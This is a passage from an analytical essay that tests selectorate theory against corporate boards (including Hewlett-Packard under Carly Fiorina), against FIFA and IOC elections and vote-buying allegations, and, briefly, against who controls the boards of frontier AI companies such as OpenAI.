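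Even so, the forecast is less independent of the earlier data than it seems, because the same companies appear on both sides of the 1997 divide. Enron and Xerox each fall in the highest category in 1997, 1998 and 1999, so they appear to account for six of the eleven successes. Both had alleged frauds in 1998, and the study codes each firm-year by what happened in the next two years. The data used to fit the model therefore already had both companies' 1996 records coded as leading to fraud, which nobody could have known at the end of 1996. A company's board and share structure seldom change much from one year to the next, so those records probably resembled the later ones on which the model was tested.

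Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also split the firms at random into two halves, fitted the model on one half and forecast the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average score was 0.785. They describe this test as more demanding but less realistic, since an auditor would normally have past data on the same client. But it is the better guide to whether the pattern holds for companies outside the original data, and 0.785 is still a respectable score.

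The forecasting model's success may not be due to selectorate theory. The model has 16 variables, including dividends, directors' fees, option grants and the number of shares, and many of them might help to predict fraud under some other theory. The paper doesn't compare its forecasts with those of a model that uses only ordinary financial data, so we can't tell how much the ideas of W and S add.

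The study also forecasts allegations of fraud, not fraud itself. Some allegations may be unfounded, and undetected frauds never reach the list. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also note that some frauds go undetected, since no manager would cheat without expecting to get away with it. The model might therefore identify the kind of company that gets caught, or the kind that the SEC chooses to investigate.

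The list of frauds for 1989 to 1999 came from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Andersen was also a client of Bueno de Mesquita's consulting firm, according to NYU Alumni Magazine. On its page for his book *The Predictioneer's Game*, Penguin Random House advertises that he worked out which of Andersen's clients were most likely to be committing fraud. These ties don't discredit the results, but they make an independent check more desirable.

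New York University's archive lists the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith only as a working paper, in a series from the university's centre for law and business. The paper appears never to have been published in a journal or replicated, and it may be the only study that tests selectorate theory on company records. Most of the relevant evidence from other researchers concerns board size, which they study for different reasons.

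### Board size and the value of a company

If directors are the core of the coalition, companies with larger boards should serve their shareholders better. The best-known study, Yermack's *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (1996), found the reverse in 452 large US industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Companies with larger boards had a lower Tobin's Q, roughly the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. The result held after he adjusted for company size, industry, growth opportunities and insider share ownership. An earlier version, Yermack (1994), found the same pattern in 792 companies.

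Bueno de Mesquita and Smith mention Yermack's finding and say that the literature is not unanimous. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because Yermack counted only directors and looked at the level of a company's value, while they also counted officers and looked at growth in value. But most of the other research suggests that large boards aren't good for shareholders, and a reader who knows only the 2004 paper would expect them to be.

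Companies choose their boards, however, so any such correlation is hard to interpret. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary firms, one with a large board and poor results and the other with a small board and good results. The first firm may need its large board to cope with harder problems, in which case shrinking the board would make its results even worse. The same objection applies to the 2004 estimates of the effect of adding three coalition members.

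German law avoids some of this problem by setting minimum board sizes. German companies have a management board, which runs the firm, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Since 1976, firms with 2,000 to 10,000 employees have needed at least 12 supervisory directors, and those with 10,000 to 20,000 have needed at least 16. *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) compares firms just below and just above the 10,000 line from 1987 to 2016. Most firms below it had exactly 12 directors and most above it had exactly 16, which suggests that many of the larger firms would have preferred a smaller board.

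Profits relative to assets were two to three percentage points lower at firms just above the 10,000-employee line, and Tobin's Q was about 0.20 lower. Jenter and his co-authors found no sign that firms had kept their workforce below the line to avoid the larger board. To guard against that possibility, they also studied the introduction of the law in 1976, when firms had less opportunity to adjust, and found that profitability fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points at the firms it affected. Both samples are small, with 67 firms in the main comparison and 38 affected firms in the other, so the exact figures are uncertain.

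This is better evidence about cause and effect than anything in the 2004 paper, and it goes against the idea that having more directors improves results for shareholders. In a later summary, Jenter and colleagues report no evidence that large boards pay executives more or dismiss chief executives less often. Their data suggest that large boards control costs less well and approve worse acquisitions. Large groups have trouble coordinating, and individual members can leave the work to others. Selectorate theory leaves out these problems because its coalition members only decide whom to support and don't manage anything together.

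A defender of the theory could fairly reply that the German law is a poor test of W. Employees' representatives hold half the seats on these boards, and they probably care more about jobs and wages than about dividends. And moving from 12 seats to 16 raises a simple majority only from seven to nine. With the worked example's inputs, the chief executive would then have to spend about 2.7% of resources to stay in office, up from about 2.3%. If the effect of a larger coalition is that small, the ordinary drawbacks of a larger committee could easily outweigh it.

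## Does coalition logic explain boardroom fights better than other accounts?

Company statistics are little help in explaining why a particular board keeps or dismisses its chief executive, so in the *Handbook* Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also follow one company closely. They use Hewlett-Packard (HP), the computer and printer maker, which Carly Fiorina ran from 1999 until its board removed her in 2005. HP had to publish its directors' names, pay and shareholdings every year, so outsiders can check much of their account.

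### The case as the theory's authors tell it

Fiorina was the first outsider to run HP in its 60-year history, according to *Hewlett-Packard Under Carly Fiorina, and After Her*, a chapter in a business book. The board that chose her had 14 members. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that three of them, Walter Hewlett, David Woodley Packard and Susan Orr, were children of the company's founders. Another three were current or retired employees. None of the 14 owed their seat to her, and some held large fortunes in HP shares.

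By the theory's logic, Fiorina needed a smaller board with more of her own people on it. HP's board shrank from 11 members in 2000 to 10 in 2001, and David Woodley Packard was among those who left. In September 2001 HP announced that it would merge with Compaq, a rival computer maker. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith don't doubt that Fiorina believed in the merger, but they think it also had a political use, because HP would have to give seats to some of Compaq's directors and this would weaken the faction that opposed her. But US securities rules forced HP to disclose its plans in advance, so she couldn't surprise her opponents with a purge as Saddam Hussein did.

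Walter Hewlett and David Woodley Packard campaigned against HP's merger with Compaq in 2002 and lost. Hewlett left the board, and five directors from Compaq joined it. By Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's count, the board then had 11 members, and Fiorina and the newcomers together would have had a majority of one. Compaq's shareholders also became HP shareholders, which enlarged the selectorate (S) and should have strengthened the loyalty norm.

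HP's outside directors earned between $100,000 and $105,000 a year from 2000 to 2003, and between $200,000 and $220,000 in 2004, although the dividend hadn't changed and the shares had done much worse than the main stock indexes. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suspect that the increase was an attempt to keep the older directors loyal to Carly Fiorina, the chief executive, though they say it may have been a coincidence. The board still forced her out in February 2005, when HP's shares stood at about $20, compared with $53 on the day before HP announced her appointment.

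They explain her failure by the large shareholders on the board, whom she couldn't win over with fees. The sums make this easy to believe. Hewlett-Packard's *Proxy Statement* (2004), the annual document describing what shareholders will vote on, lists the Packard family's charitable foundation as holding about 164 million shares at the end of 2003. A one-dollar fall in the share price would cost an owner of that size $164 million, and an extra $100,000 in fees would offset a fall of less than a tenth of a cent. One long-serving director directly held 8,080 shares. Leaving aside his options, the same $100,000 would offset a fall of about $12 a share.

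### What the company's filings add

The filings broadly confirm this account. Hewlett-Packard's *Proxy Statement* of January 1999 lists 14 directors, and its *Proxy Statement* for the 2001 meeting lists 10. Only nine seats were up for election in 2001, and the board asked shareholders to amend the company's charter to reduce the number of directors. So at least part of the reduction was public and had the shareholders' consent.

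The 2002 contest threatened Fiorina's job less than the *Handbook* implies. The shareholders were voting on the merger, though Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe the contest as an attempt to defeat the board's candidates at the annual meeting. Losing the vote would have badly damaged Fiorina, but it would not have removed her or any other director.

Her majority on the new board also looks doubtful. One of the five Compaq directors had left by the end of 2002. Of the 11 directors in January 2004, seven (including Fiorina) had sat on HP's board before the merger and four had come from Compaq. Even with her own vote and all four of theirs, she would have been one vote short of a majority.

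The biggest problem is that large shareholders on the board can't explain Fiorina's dismissal. None of the founders' children was still a director by then. Hewlett-Packard reported in 2005 that every director held less than 1% of the shares, and that all directors and executive officers together held 0.7%, mostly as options they had not yet exercised. The Packard Foundation's stake had fallen below 5% the previous September. Large owners on the board do help to explain the revolt of 2001 and 2002, which Fiorina survived.

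The filings also suggest a more ordinary reason for the pay rise. The board approved it in November 2003, after its compensation committee reviewed market data. The committee's chairman, Philip Condit, retired from the board at the March 2004 meeting, just as the higher rate took effect. Directors normally had to take at least 75% of the retainer in HP shares or options, and they had to build up a holding worth twice the retainer (three times from November 2004). Most of the extra pay therefore came in shares or options, which have features of both private and public goods.

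The *Handbook* omits a fact that supports its argument. At that same March meeting, the board shrank from 11 members to nine, so HP was paying fewer people more, as the theory would predict. The sums were tiny for HP, though. Eight outside directors at $200,000 each cost $1.6 million a year, while dividends came to nearly $1 billion. If Fiorina meant the money to secure the directors' loyalty, it worked for less than eleven months.

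### Four rival explanations

Other theories of corporate governance explain the same events without counting supporters. Agency theory is the oldest. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling describe a manager who owns her whole company and so bears the full cost of any luxury she buys with its money. If she sells 90% of the shares, she bears only ten cents of each dollar she spends this way. Investors expect this and pay less for the shares, which gives her a reason to accept audits and other restraints. Agency costs are the cost of those restraints plus any waste that remains.

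At the end of 2003 Fiorina directly held about 0.012% of HP, so if the company wasted a million dollars, she lost about $115 as a shareholder, or somewhat more counting her options. Agency theorists would expect a manager in this position to favour mergers that make her company bigger, and large owners to object.

In Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach's 1998 model, the board is the outcome of bargaining. Directors don't know how able a chief executive is and learn about it from the company's results. A successful chief executive is hard to replace, so she can bargain for higher pay and friendlier directors, who will examine her less closely. After poor results she loses this advantage, and the board becomes more independent and more likely to investigate and replace her. Selectorate theory usually takes the size of the coalition as given and uses it to explain how the leader behaves,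 whereas in this model the make-up of the board depends on how well the leader has done.

Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried's *Pay without Performance* (2004) explains executive pay by managerial power. Directors are supposed to bargain over pay on the shareholders' behalf, but they also want to keep their seats, which the chief executive can influence, and they gain little personally from a tough bargain. According to Bebchuk and Fried, executives therefore have a large say in their own pay, limited mainly by the outrage that excessive pay would cause among investors and the press. This account is the closest to selectorate theory, since both describe directors and chief executives exchanging favours. The main difference is that Bebchuk and Fried explain what the chief executive receives rather than what she gives, which is Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's subject.

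The last rival explanation is that boards dismiss chief executives when the company does badly. The title of Fortune's *Why Carly's Big Bet Is Failing* (2005) describes the merger as failing.

The table sets out how each account would most naturally explain the main events at HP.

| Account | Smaller board, 1999–2001 | Higher directors' pay, 2004 | Dismissal, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectorate theory | Fewer people to keep loyal | A reward for loyalty | She could no longer satisfy her coalition |
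| Agency theory | A small group monitors better | Pay in shares gives directors an owner's interest | The board acted for shareholders |
| Bargaining | Early success gave her leverage | No clear prediction | Poor results changed the directors' view of her ability |
| Managerial power | Directors owed her their seats | Directors and executives do each other favours | Criticism outweighed the directors' ties to her |
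| Poor performance | No prediction | No prediction | The shares had lagged for years |

### Which facts separate them?

Walter Hewlett's revolt doesn't show whether agency theory or selectorate theory explains boardroom fights better, because both predict that a director who owns a lot of stock will care more about its price than about his fee.

The early cuts to the board fit selectorate theory better than bargaining theory. HP sent out its proxy statements in January in those years, so the cut to 11 directors probably came within about six months of Fiorina's arrival, before she had results to bargain with. Selectorate theorists expect a new leader to rebuild her coalition at once. But it isn't clear that the cuts were her idea. Yermack had reported a few years earlier that companies with small boards were worth more, and HP's directors may have reached the same view without her.

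The timing of her dismissal is hard for two of the accounts to explain. HP's shares reached their lowest point, about $12, in September 2002. If poor performance alone explained dismissals, the board should have dismissed her then, not after the price had recovered to about $20. Selectorate theory explains the timing even less well, since almost every factor in the theory had moved in her favour by 2005. The board was smaller, S was larger, the directors' pay had doubled and the founders' children had left. The theory implies that she was safer than ever. Hermalin and Weisbach's model explains the timing more easily, because directors who had just staked their own reputations on the merger would need a few years of results to judge it.

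The most important evidence may be what happened to the directors who removed her. On 7 February 2005 the board brought back Thomas Perkins, a former Compaq director who had left the previous year, and Fiorina was out the next day. Perkins had first joined the board through the merger, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would have expected him to support her. All eight remaining directors then stood for re-election as the board's own candidates.

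This is a problem for the theory because the loyalty norm depends on defectors expecting to lose their places. On a company board, the defectors choose the new leader and usually keep their seats, at least at first. In the earlier illustration, giving defectors a 90% chance of keeping their places raises the share of company resources the chief executive must spend from 3.4% to about 48%. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith partly acknowledge this when they write that directors who have removed one chief executive won't make it easy for the next one to remove them. The W/S calculation fits better when an outside challenger brings his own list of directors, as in a proxy contest for control.

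Fiorina also left with severance pay that the press put at about $21 million. Selectorate theory doesn't explain why anyone would reward a leader who has already lost power. Bebchuk and Fried's explanation is that directors who want to avoid an ugly fight with a colleague can use shareholders' money to make her departure easier.

Mark Hurd, who succeeded Carly Fiorina at HP, is a counterexample to the simple view that boards remove chief executives for poor performance. He ran HP well by most measures, and the board still forced him out in 2010 over a personal scandal. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith take this as proof that ruling well doesn't keep a leader in office. But the case is awkward for their theory too, because it implies that a chief executive who delivers for shareholders and has had five years to shape his board should be very safe.

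Selectorate theory seems most useful for understanding the manoeuvres of 1999 to 2002, but the bargaining model explains the dismissal better. This judgement is based on one company, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith picked because it made a good story. Data from many companies on how often directors lose their seats after removing a chief executive would be more informative.

### How far is a company like a state?

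A state's subjects usually can't leave, and its rulers can break their promises. Companies differ from states on both points. Some of these differences change the size of the winning coalition (W) or the selectorate (S), while others fall outside the model.

#### Shareholders can sell

When a shareholder sells, the buyer gets the vote, so the selectorate's membership changes but its size need not. This may often protect the chief executive, because the unhappiest owners leave instead of organising against her. The Packard Foundation had opposed HP's merger with Compaq. Under an agreement from September 2002, about six months after the shareholders' vote, it began selling its shares back to HP. Between December 2003 and February 2005 alone, HP paid it $1.38 billion for 68.8 million shares. The foundation may only have wanted a more varied portfolio, but an influential opponent still gave up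 many of its votes for cash, a more peaceful exit than a dictator can usually arrange.

#### Rivals can buy the company

A bidder who buys most of the shares can elect a new board even if the old one objects. During the bid, W changes from a majority of the directors to the holders of a majority of the shares. Because the bidder pays these shareholders immediately, they needn't care whether they would stay in the bidder's coalition afterwards, and the incumbent loses its main advantage over a rival.

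Boards can defend against a hostile bid with a "poison pill", which lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if the bidder's stake passes a set limit. HP ended its pill in January 2003. That July, after a shareholder vote, it promised to put any new pill to shareholders unless the directors' legal duties required otherwise. But HP was worth about $70 billion at the end of that year, so few bidders could have afforded it. A hostile bid cannot succeed at a company whose founders hold most of the votes.

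#### Staff can leave

Employees usually have no vote, so they aren't in the formal coalition. But if a group of them is hard to replace and could leave together, the chief executive can't do without them, and they belong to the de facto coalition. W is then larger than it would be under the company's formal rules alone. At HP, which had about 142,000 employees in 2004, probably no group below the top managers was in this position. In a small company that depends on a few dozen specialists, the de facto coalition could be much larger than the formal one.

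Staff with offers from other employers also cost more to keep, even if nobody is trying to replace the chief executive. The model leaves this out because a defector can get only u(m), what the same organisation gives to outsiders.

#### Courts enforce duties and contracts

Directors have legal duties to the company and its shareholders, so a court can stop them from handing its money to themselves and their friends. The model leaves out this limit on private goods. The limit is loose, though, because judges in the United States are reluctant to second-guess business decisions. After HP's merger vote, Walter Hewlett sued in Delaware, claiming that management had improperly won Deutsche Bank's votes. The judge heard the case within weeks and ruled for HP.

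Contract law is probably the more important difference. A rival for the top job can make his promises binding by signing a contract that guarantees someone a salary or severance payment for several years, and a merger agreement can reserve seats on the new board. Where such contracts are possible, a defector's prospects are better than W/S, and the incumbent must pay more for loyalty. Severance contracts also soften the loss of the job for a chief executive. In the model she gets nothing once she is out of office, which fits a deposed dictator much better than it fits Fiorina.

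#### Customers can go elsewhere

Customers normally belong to neither W nor S, since they have no say in who runs the company. They affect its resources (R), which the model holds fixed. A chief executive who neglects the business to look after insiders will lose customers to competitors and soon have less to give anyone, whereas a ruler with oil revenue can do this for much longer. However, a customer, lender or supplier belongs to the de facto coalition if its withdrawal would bring the chief executive down.

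An organisation outside government that has no shares to sell, can't be bought and faces no competitor would be much more like a state, so the theory should fit it better than it fits HP.

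## What do FIFA and the Olympic committee show about small electorates?

FIFA, the world governing body of football, is much more like a state than Hewlett-Packard was, because its members can't realistically leave. They are national football associations, and only FIFA's members can play in the World Cup. FIFA is also a useful case because two electorates of very different sizes have made its most important decisions.

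### Two electorates

FIFA's national associations elect its president at a congress, with one vote each. According to *Who is standing in the FIFA presidential election* (2026), San Marino, last in the world rankings, has as much say as Spain, the world champions. The selectorate (S) had 209 members in 2015 and has 211 now, so a president needed the support of 105 associations (W) then and needs 106 now.

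FIFA's executive committee, which had 24 seats, used to choose the hosts of the World Cup. In December 2010 it gave the 2018 tournament to Russia and the 2022 tournament to Qatar. FIFA had suspended two members over allegations that they had offered to sell their votes, so 22 people voted and 12 votes were enough to win.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) discussed this vote in *The Dictator's Handbook*, a talk about their book at the Carnegie Council in New York. Smith argued that a bidder who needs only 12 votes for a tournament with a budget of about $4 billion does better by paying the voters than by improving the stadiums. He cited an allegation in a BBC programme that a vote cost about $800,000. He also said, incorrectly, that the same committee chose the president, who has to satisfy about nine times as many voters as a bidder does.

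Committee members didn't always want money. According to *Bid process for World Cup a farce*, a 2010 opinion column in The Japan Times, four Asian members were angry that Asia had so few places at the World Cup. They blamed Sepp Blatter, then FIFA's president, who wanted South Africa to host the 2006 tournament, so they voted for Germany, which won by one vote.

### How development money buys loyalty

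A FIFA president needs far more votes than a bidder did, but small grants can win many of them, as Richau, Emrich and Follert (2019) explain in *Quid Pro Quo!*. FIFA distributes some of its money by fixed rules, such as prize money, and some at its leaders' discretion, such as grants for projects that associations propose. A grant that would hardly matter to the German association can transform a poor one, and each association has one vote. African and Asian associations, many of them poor, hold 100 of the 211 votes.

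João Havelange, FIFA president from 1974 to 1998, built this system with money from sponsors such as Adidas and Coca-Cola. Blatter, his successor, continued it for 17 years, and before the 2011 election he promised to put $1 billion into development if he won. Richau and colleagues think such campaign promises mattered less than constant support between elections, when both presidents kept visiting small associations.

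Blatter's voters stayed loyal to him during a criminal investigation. On 27 May 2015 Swiss police arrested seven football officials in Zurich at the request of American prosecutors. Two days later 133 associations voted to re-elect Blatter, and 73 voted for Prince Ali of Jordan. Blatter was short of the two-thirds he needed to win in the first round, but Prince Ali then withdrew. Four days later Blatter announced that he would step down. Richau and colleagues write that the accusations had become too serious for him to stay. He still had his voters' support, and the basic selectorate model doesn't account for pressure from foreign prosecutors.

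Richau and colleagues draw on public choice theory, the economic study of political decisions, and on older research into political machines, rather than on selectorate theory. A political machine exists less to advance principles than to keep its leaders in office and distribute income to its supporters, and it works best where voters are poor. Richau and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal because there have been too few FIFA elections for statistical analysis.

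Richau and colleagues' account differs from selectorate theory on who gets left out. In the company model of 2004, the leader settles on a fixed group of favourites. Richau and colleagues think FIFA's leaders should vary which associations they disappoint from year to year, so that only a minority is always unhappy. They also expect that heavy use of discretionary money would drive sponsors away, leaving less to distribute.

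Other public choice theorists study FIFA with the model that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which compares two costs of any voting rule. External costs are those that a decision imposes on people who didn't agree to it. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. As a rule requires more votes, external costs fall and decision costs rise, and the best rule has the lowest total. When 12 people could choose a World Cup host, decision costs were low and nearly everyone else in football bore the external costs. The model identifies the rule that members would want but doesn't predict how a leader will behave under it.

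*The FIFA Scandal and the Distorted Influence of Small States* reaches a similar conclusion by another route, arguing that FIFA's unusual structure gave officials from small countries, such as Trinidad and Tobago, the chance to outmanoeuvre those from larger ones. Of these writers, only Bueno de Mesquita and Smith apply selectorate theory itself.

### Did a larger vote change what bidders bought?

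After the scandal over the 2010 votes, FIFA let its whole congress choose the World Cup host. Smith had recommended a bigger change, with three or four voters per country, about 600 people in all, or even, for the Olympics, every medal winner from the previous Games. As evidence, he cited the International Olympic Committee (IOC), where a bidder needed about 55 votes and each cost about $200,000, a quarter of the FIFA price.

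Menary (2011) reported a third price. Mohammed Bin Hammam, who was trying to replace Blatter as president, allegedly offered Caribbean football officials $40,000 each for their support. The last column of the table shows each price multiplied by the number of votes needed for a majority.

| Vote | Votes needed | Alleged price per vote | Cost of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFA executive committee, choosing a World Cup host | 12 | $800,000 | $9.6 million |
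| IOC, choosing an Olympic host | 55 | $200,000 | $11 million |
| FIFA congress, choosing a president | 105 | $40,000 | $4.2 million |

The price per vote falls as W rises, as the theory predicts for private goods. But the total cost of winning was about the same in the FIFA committee and the IOC, so on these figures a larger electorate only spread the bribes among more voters. Either total is tiny for a government that plans to spend billions on a tournament. Even at $800,000 each, 106 votes would cost only about $85 million. The figures come from three allegations about different kinds of election, so they can't show much more than that bribery was affordable in all of them.

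If a larger electorate reduces bribery, it probably does so because a secret is harder to keep among a hundred people than among a dozen, or because bidders find it easier to offer something all the voters want than to bribe them. Menary worried that giving power to all the associations would spread corruption. This is compatible with Smith's argument, because smaller bribes could go to more people.

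The congress has held one contested vote on a World Cup host, in June 2018, when it chose a joint bid by the United States, Canada and Mexico over Morocco's by 134 votes to 65. The winners forecast a profit of about $11 billion for FIFA, more than twice Morocco's forecast, and FIFA's profits pay for grants to every association. This looks like the change the theory predicts, from private goods towards goods that all the voters share. However, FIFA also published each association's vote, which may have discouraged bribery whatever the size of W.

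There has been no contest since. FIFA's council, the 37-member body that replaced the executive committee, agreed on a single bid for 2030 in advance. It accepted bids for 2034 only from Asia and Oceania, and only Saudi Arabia bid. In December 2024 the congress approved the hosts of both tournaments by acclamation. So although 211 associations now have a formal vote, a much smaller group can still decide the result by controlling which bids reach the vote.

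### The Olympic committee and long presidencies

The IOC has about 100 members, who elect its president and new members, so the selectorate largely chooses itself. In 1995 the members awarded the 2002 Winter Olympics to Salt Lake City. Journalists reported in late 1998 that the city's bid committee had given members and their relatives cash, university scholarships and other benefits. Ten members lost or gave up their seats. A judge acquitted the bid's two leaders of all criminal charges in 2003.

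The IOC's electorate was more than four times the size of FIFA's executive committee, yet bidders still found it worthwhile to offer private goods to individuals. The economist Andrew Zimbalist, quoted in The Washington Times (2015) after the arrests in Zurich, blames the market, in which the IOC and FIFA are each the only seller of something that many cities or countries want. Bidders therefore have good reason to pay the people who decide. This fits the selectorate account, since a monopoly creates the money and the size of W affects who gets it.

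Presidents of Olympic sports federations averaged at least 14 years in office as of 2013, according to *Most sports federations fail to meet basic principles of good governance* (2015) by Play the Game, a Danish organisation that studies sports governance. Of 35 federations, 21 had no term limits for officials. Play the Game gave FIFA the highest score of all on six indicators of good governance, although FIFA got the lowest possible mark on term limits. The researchers warned that the scores measure rules and procedures, not corruption.

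Selectorate theory predicts long tenure for leaders with small coalitions, but the loyalty norm can't explain much of the long tenure here, because a supporter has an even chance of being in a rival's majority when each member has one vote and the president needs half of them. A lack of rivals seems a better explanation. Play the Game's *A consultant's view* (2016) notes that many federation presidents receive no salary, which limits who can stand. Richau and colleagues also point out that only the incumbent can hand out grants before the election.

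Term limits can remove a president whose supporters would keep him. Juan Antonio Samaranch led the IOC for 21 years, but its reforms after the Salt Lake City scandal limited later presidents to 12. The Conversation's *Some sports leaders are trying to defy term limits* mentions reports that the IOC was considering a change that would let Thomas Bach stay longer. He left on schedule in 2025. The article also describes the Asian Football Confederation's vote to abolish term limits for its president and council. FIFA adopted a limit of three four-year terms in 2016, and its members now disagree about what counts as a term.

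### Gianni Infantino's fight for a fourth term

Gianni Infantino succeeded Blatter in February 2016 and stood unopposed in 2019 and 2023. In July 2026 the press revealed his plan to sell private investors a stake in a new company that would control the commercial rights to FIFA's tournaments. Dunbar (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Infantino had offered each association $20 million to support the plan, in *Infantino's opponents at FIFA call for $10M payments to federations*. Sports Illustrated put the offer at $40 million in *Gianni Infantino*.

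UEFA, the European confederation, threatened to boycott FIFA's competitions, and Infantino dropped the plan within days. FIFA's secretary general called the affair shameful and one of Infantino's advisers resigned, according to iDNES.cz's *Infantino svolal krizovou schůzku, vedení FIFA letí do Maroka*. The confederations for Europe, Asia, and North and Central America and the Caribbean all asked him to resign. UEFA could stop the plan because a World Cup without European teams would be worth much less. Removing Infantino was harder because it took votes, and UEFA's 55 members were enough to demand an emergency congress, which takes 43, but far short of a majority.

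His opponents then tried to outbid him. In September the leaders of UEFA and CONCACAF (the North and Central American and Caribbean confederation) asked FIFA to pay each association an extra $10 million from its reserves, and promised that existing funding would continue in full. In selectorate terms, they were trying to make a rival's promises believable.

In October Infantino apologised to FIFA's council and proposed raising payments to $25 million per association for 2027 to 2030. The current figure is $8 million over four years, according to Liputan6's *Gianni Infantino Umumkan Rencana Dana FIFA Naik Jadi 25 Juta Dolar AS* (2026). The proposed payments to 211 associations total about $5.3 billion. Goal, in *Gianni Infantino issues public apology*, reported that FIFA expected a surplus of $5.2 to $5.6 billion, so the proposal would give away nearly all of it. The associations will vote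 on the money at the same congress that elects the president, in Rabat on 18 March 2027.

This fits the theory quite well. With the same inputs as the earlier company illustration, a leader who needs 106 supporters out of 211 must spend about 47% of resources to stay in office, far more than a chief executive with a board of twelve. Those inputs are arbitrary, but a president who depends on half his selectorate should have to be generous, and he became much more generous when rivals appeared.

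The money seems to be winning Infantino support. Brown (2026) reported in *African associations back Infantino as he promises more funding* that all 54 African associations had pledged to support him. The head of the Asian confederation, who had accused Infantino of a breach of trust, endorsed him later in October, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Infantino laughs off resignation talk* (2026). South America has also backed him. If every association in these three confederations followed its leaders, he would have 110 votes, four more than he needs for a majority.

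National associations may not all vote as their confederation's leaders want. In 2016 the leaders of African football endorsed Sheikh Salman, who still heads the Asian confederation, but he lost to Infantino by 88 votes to 115. If confederation leaders could reliably deliver their members' votes, Infantino's de facto coalition would be three people. The 2016 result suggests it is larger, though probably well below the 106 needed for a majority.

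Two rivals to Infantino submitted candidacies before the November deadline: Philippe Diallo, president of the French federation, and Kohzo Tashima, a former head of the Japanese one. FIFA's electoral committee still has to approve all three candidates (Gallagher, 2026, *FIFA receives three presidential bids as Infantino faces challengers*). With three candidates, a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes to win in the first round. Diallo has the backing of the European associations with seats on UEFA's executive committee or FIFA's council, but UEFA hasn't claimed that all 55 of its members support him.

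Infantino's right to stand is also in dispute. Miguel Maduro, a former head of FIFA's governance committee, argues that FIFA's statutes bar a fourth term. Infantino replies that his first three years only completed Blatter's unfinished term. FIFA's council, which Infantino chairs, unanimously agreed with him in December 2022, according to Fakti.bg's *Infantino faces three rivals for FIFA presidency*. A term limit does little to constrain a leader whose supporters decide how to count the terms.

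### People without a vote

Both sides in the 2026 dispute have said that football belongs to everyone. FairSquare (2024), a human rights group, put it more strongly: "No one owns football. It is the common property of humanity." Yet the people who play and watch football are outside the selectorate, because they have no vote in FIFA's elections and no chance of joining the president's coalition.

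This limits what a larger W can achieve, because a good counts as public at FIFA if it reaches all the associations, as the $25 million grants do. Supporters' groups complained about ticket prices at the World Cup that funds the grants, but an association's officials had no reason to vote against higher prices that paid for their own grant. The migrant workers who built Qatar's stadiums had even less say. Even if every association had to agree, outsiders would still bear what Buchanan and Tullock call external costs.

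Supporters' interests differ, though. Richau and colleagues note that FIFA moves money from rich countries to poor ones, so a young player in Cape Verde may gain from a system that annoys a season-ticket holder in Munich. It's unclear how much reaches players, since some development money allegedly goes to officials.

People outside the selectorate can still withhold their money. In 2019, Richau and colleagues found no sign that scandals had reduced football's audience. Sponsors have been only slightly more demanding. Four of them, including Visa and Coca-Cola, called for Blatter's resignation in October 2015, four months after he had said he would step down.

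*FIFA's One Association-One Vote Rule* (2024), a law review article, recommends replacing equal votes with blocks for each confederation, as a more effective way to run FIFA, which is in practice a corporation. Selectorate theory suggests this is the wrong direction, because a president would have fewer people to satisfy. Smith's idea to let thousands of medal winners choose Olympic hosts would at least give a vote to people who have competed in the Games.

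Members of a trade union can usually vote for its leaders, directly or through delegates, but a wide electorate doesn't guarantee a real contest. The sociologist Robert Michels argued over a century ago that the leaders of such organisations tend to become a permanent elite. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an exception, the American printers' union. It had two lasting parties, and its officers regularly lost elections. The book attributes much of this to the printers' close social life, which let an opposition organise without the leaders' help. It also points out that officers earned little more than ordinary printers, so they had less to lose from defeat. The printers' opposition was already organised when an election came, whereas at FIFA, UEFA turned to Diallo only after Arsène Wenger, the former Arsenal manager, had declined to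 run.

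## Who can remove the head of a frontier AI company?

The heads of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, answer to far fewer people than FIFA's president, who answers to 211 voters. In December 2026 the leading American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026. At each company the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, so the chief executive's security depends on who can replace the directors, a power ordinary shareholders rarely have.

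### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital. In October 2025 it reorganised that business as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Microsoft held roughly 27% of it immediately afterwards, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. OpenAI says that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, and that staff, former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. New investors have since diluted these stakes.

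The foundation controls the company through its right to appoint all the directors and replace them at any time, which is separate from its 26% stake. Microsoft had a slightly larger stake but has no comparable right.

The foundation's board had fewer than ten members in October 2025, and they choose their successors, much as IOC members do. Nearly all of them, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sat on the company's board. About five votes would have been enough to dismiss him. Selectorate theory gives little reason to expect Altman to be secure in this position, because directors who voted him out would probably keep their seats, as at Hewlett-Packard. He has to rely on the directors' goodwill and on people outside the boardroom, such as the staff who made an earlier board take him back in November 2023.

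OpenAI is still a private company. In June 2026 it confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, but had not decided when to list (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman has suggested that a listing is unlikely before 2027. The draft doesn't change anyone's votes, but a listing might create pressure to change them. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI, faced with a poor valuation because of its structure, asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement with the company. That agreement is one of the few outside obstacles to weakening the foundation.

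### Anthropic's trust and its founders

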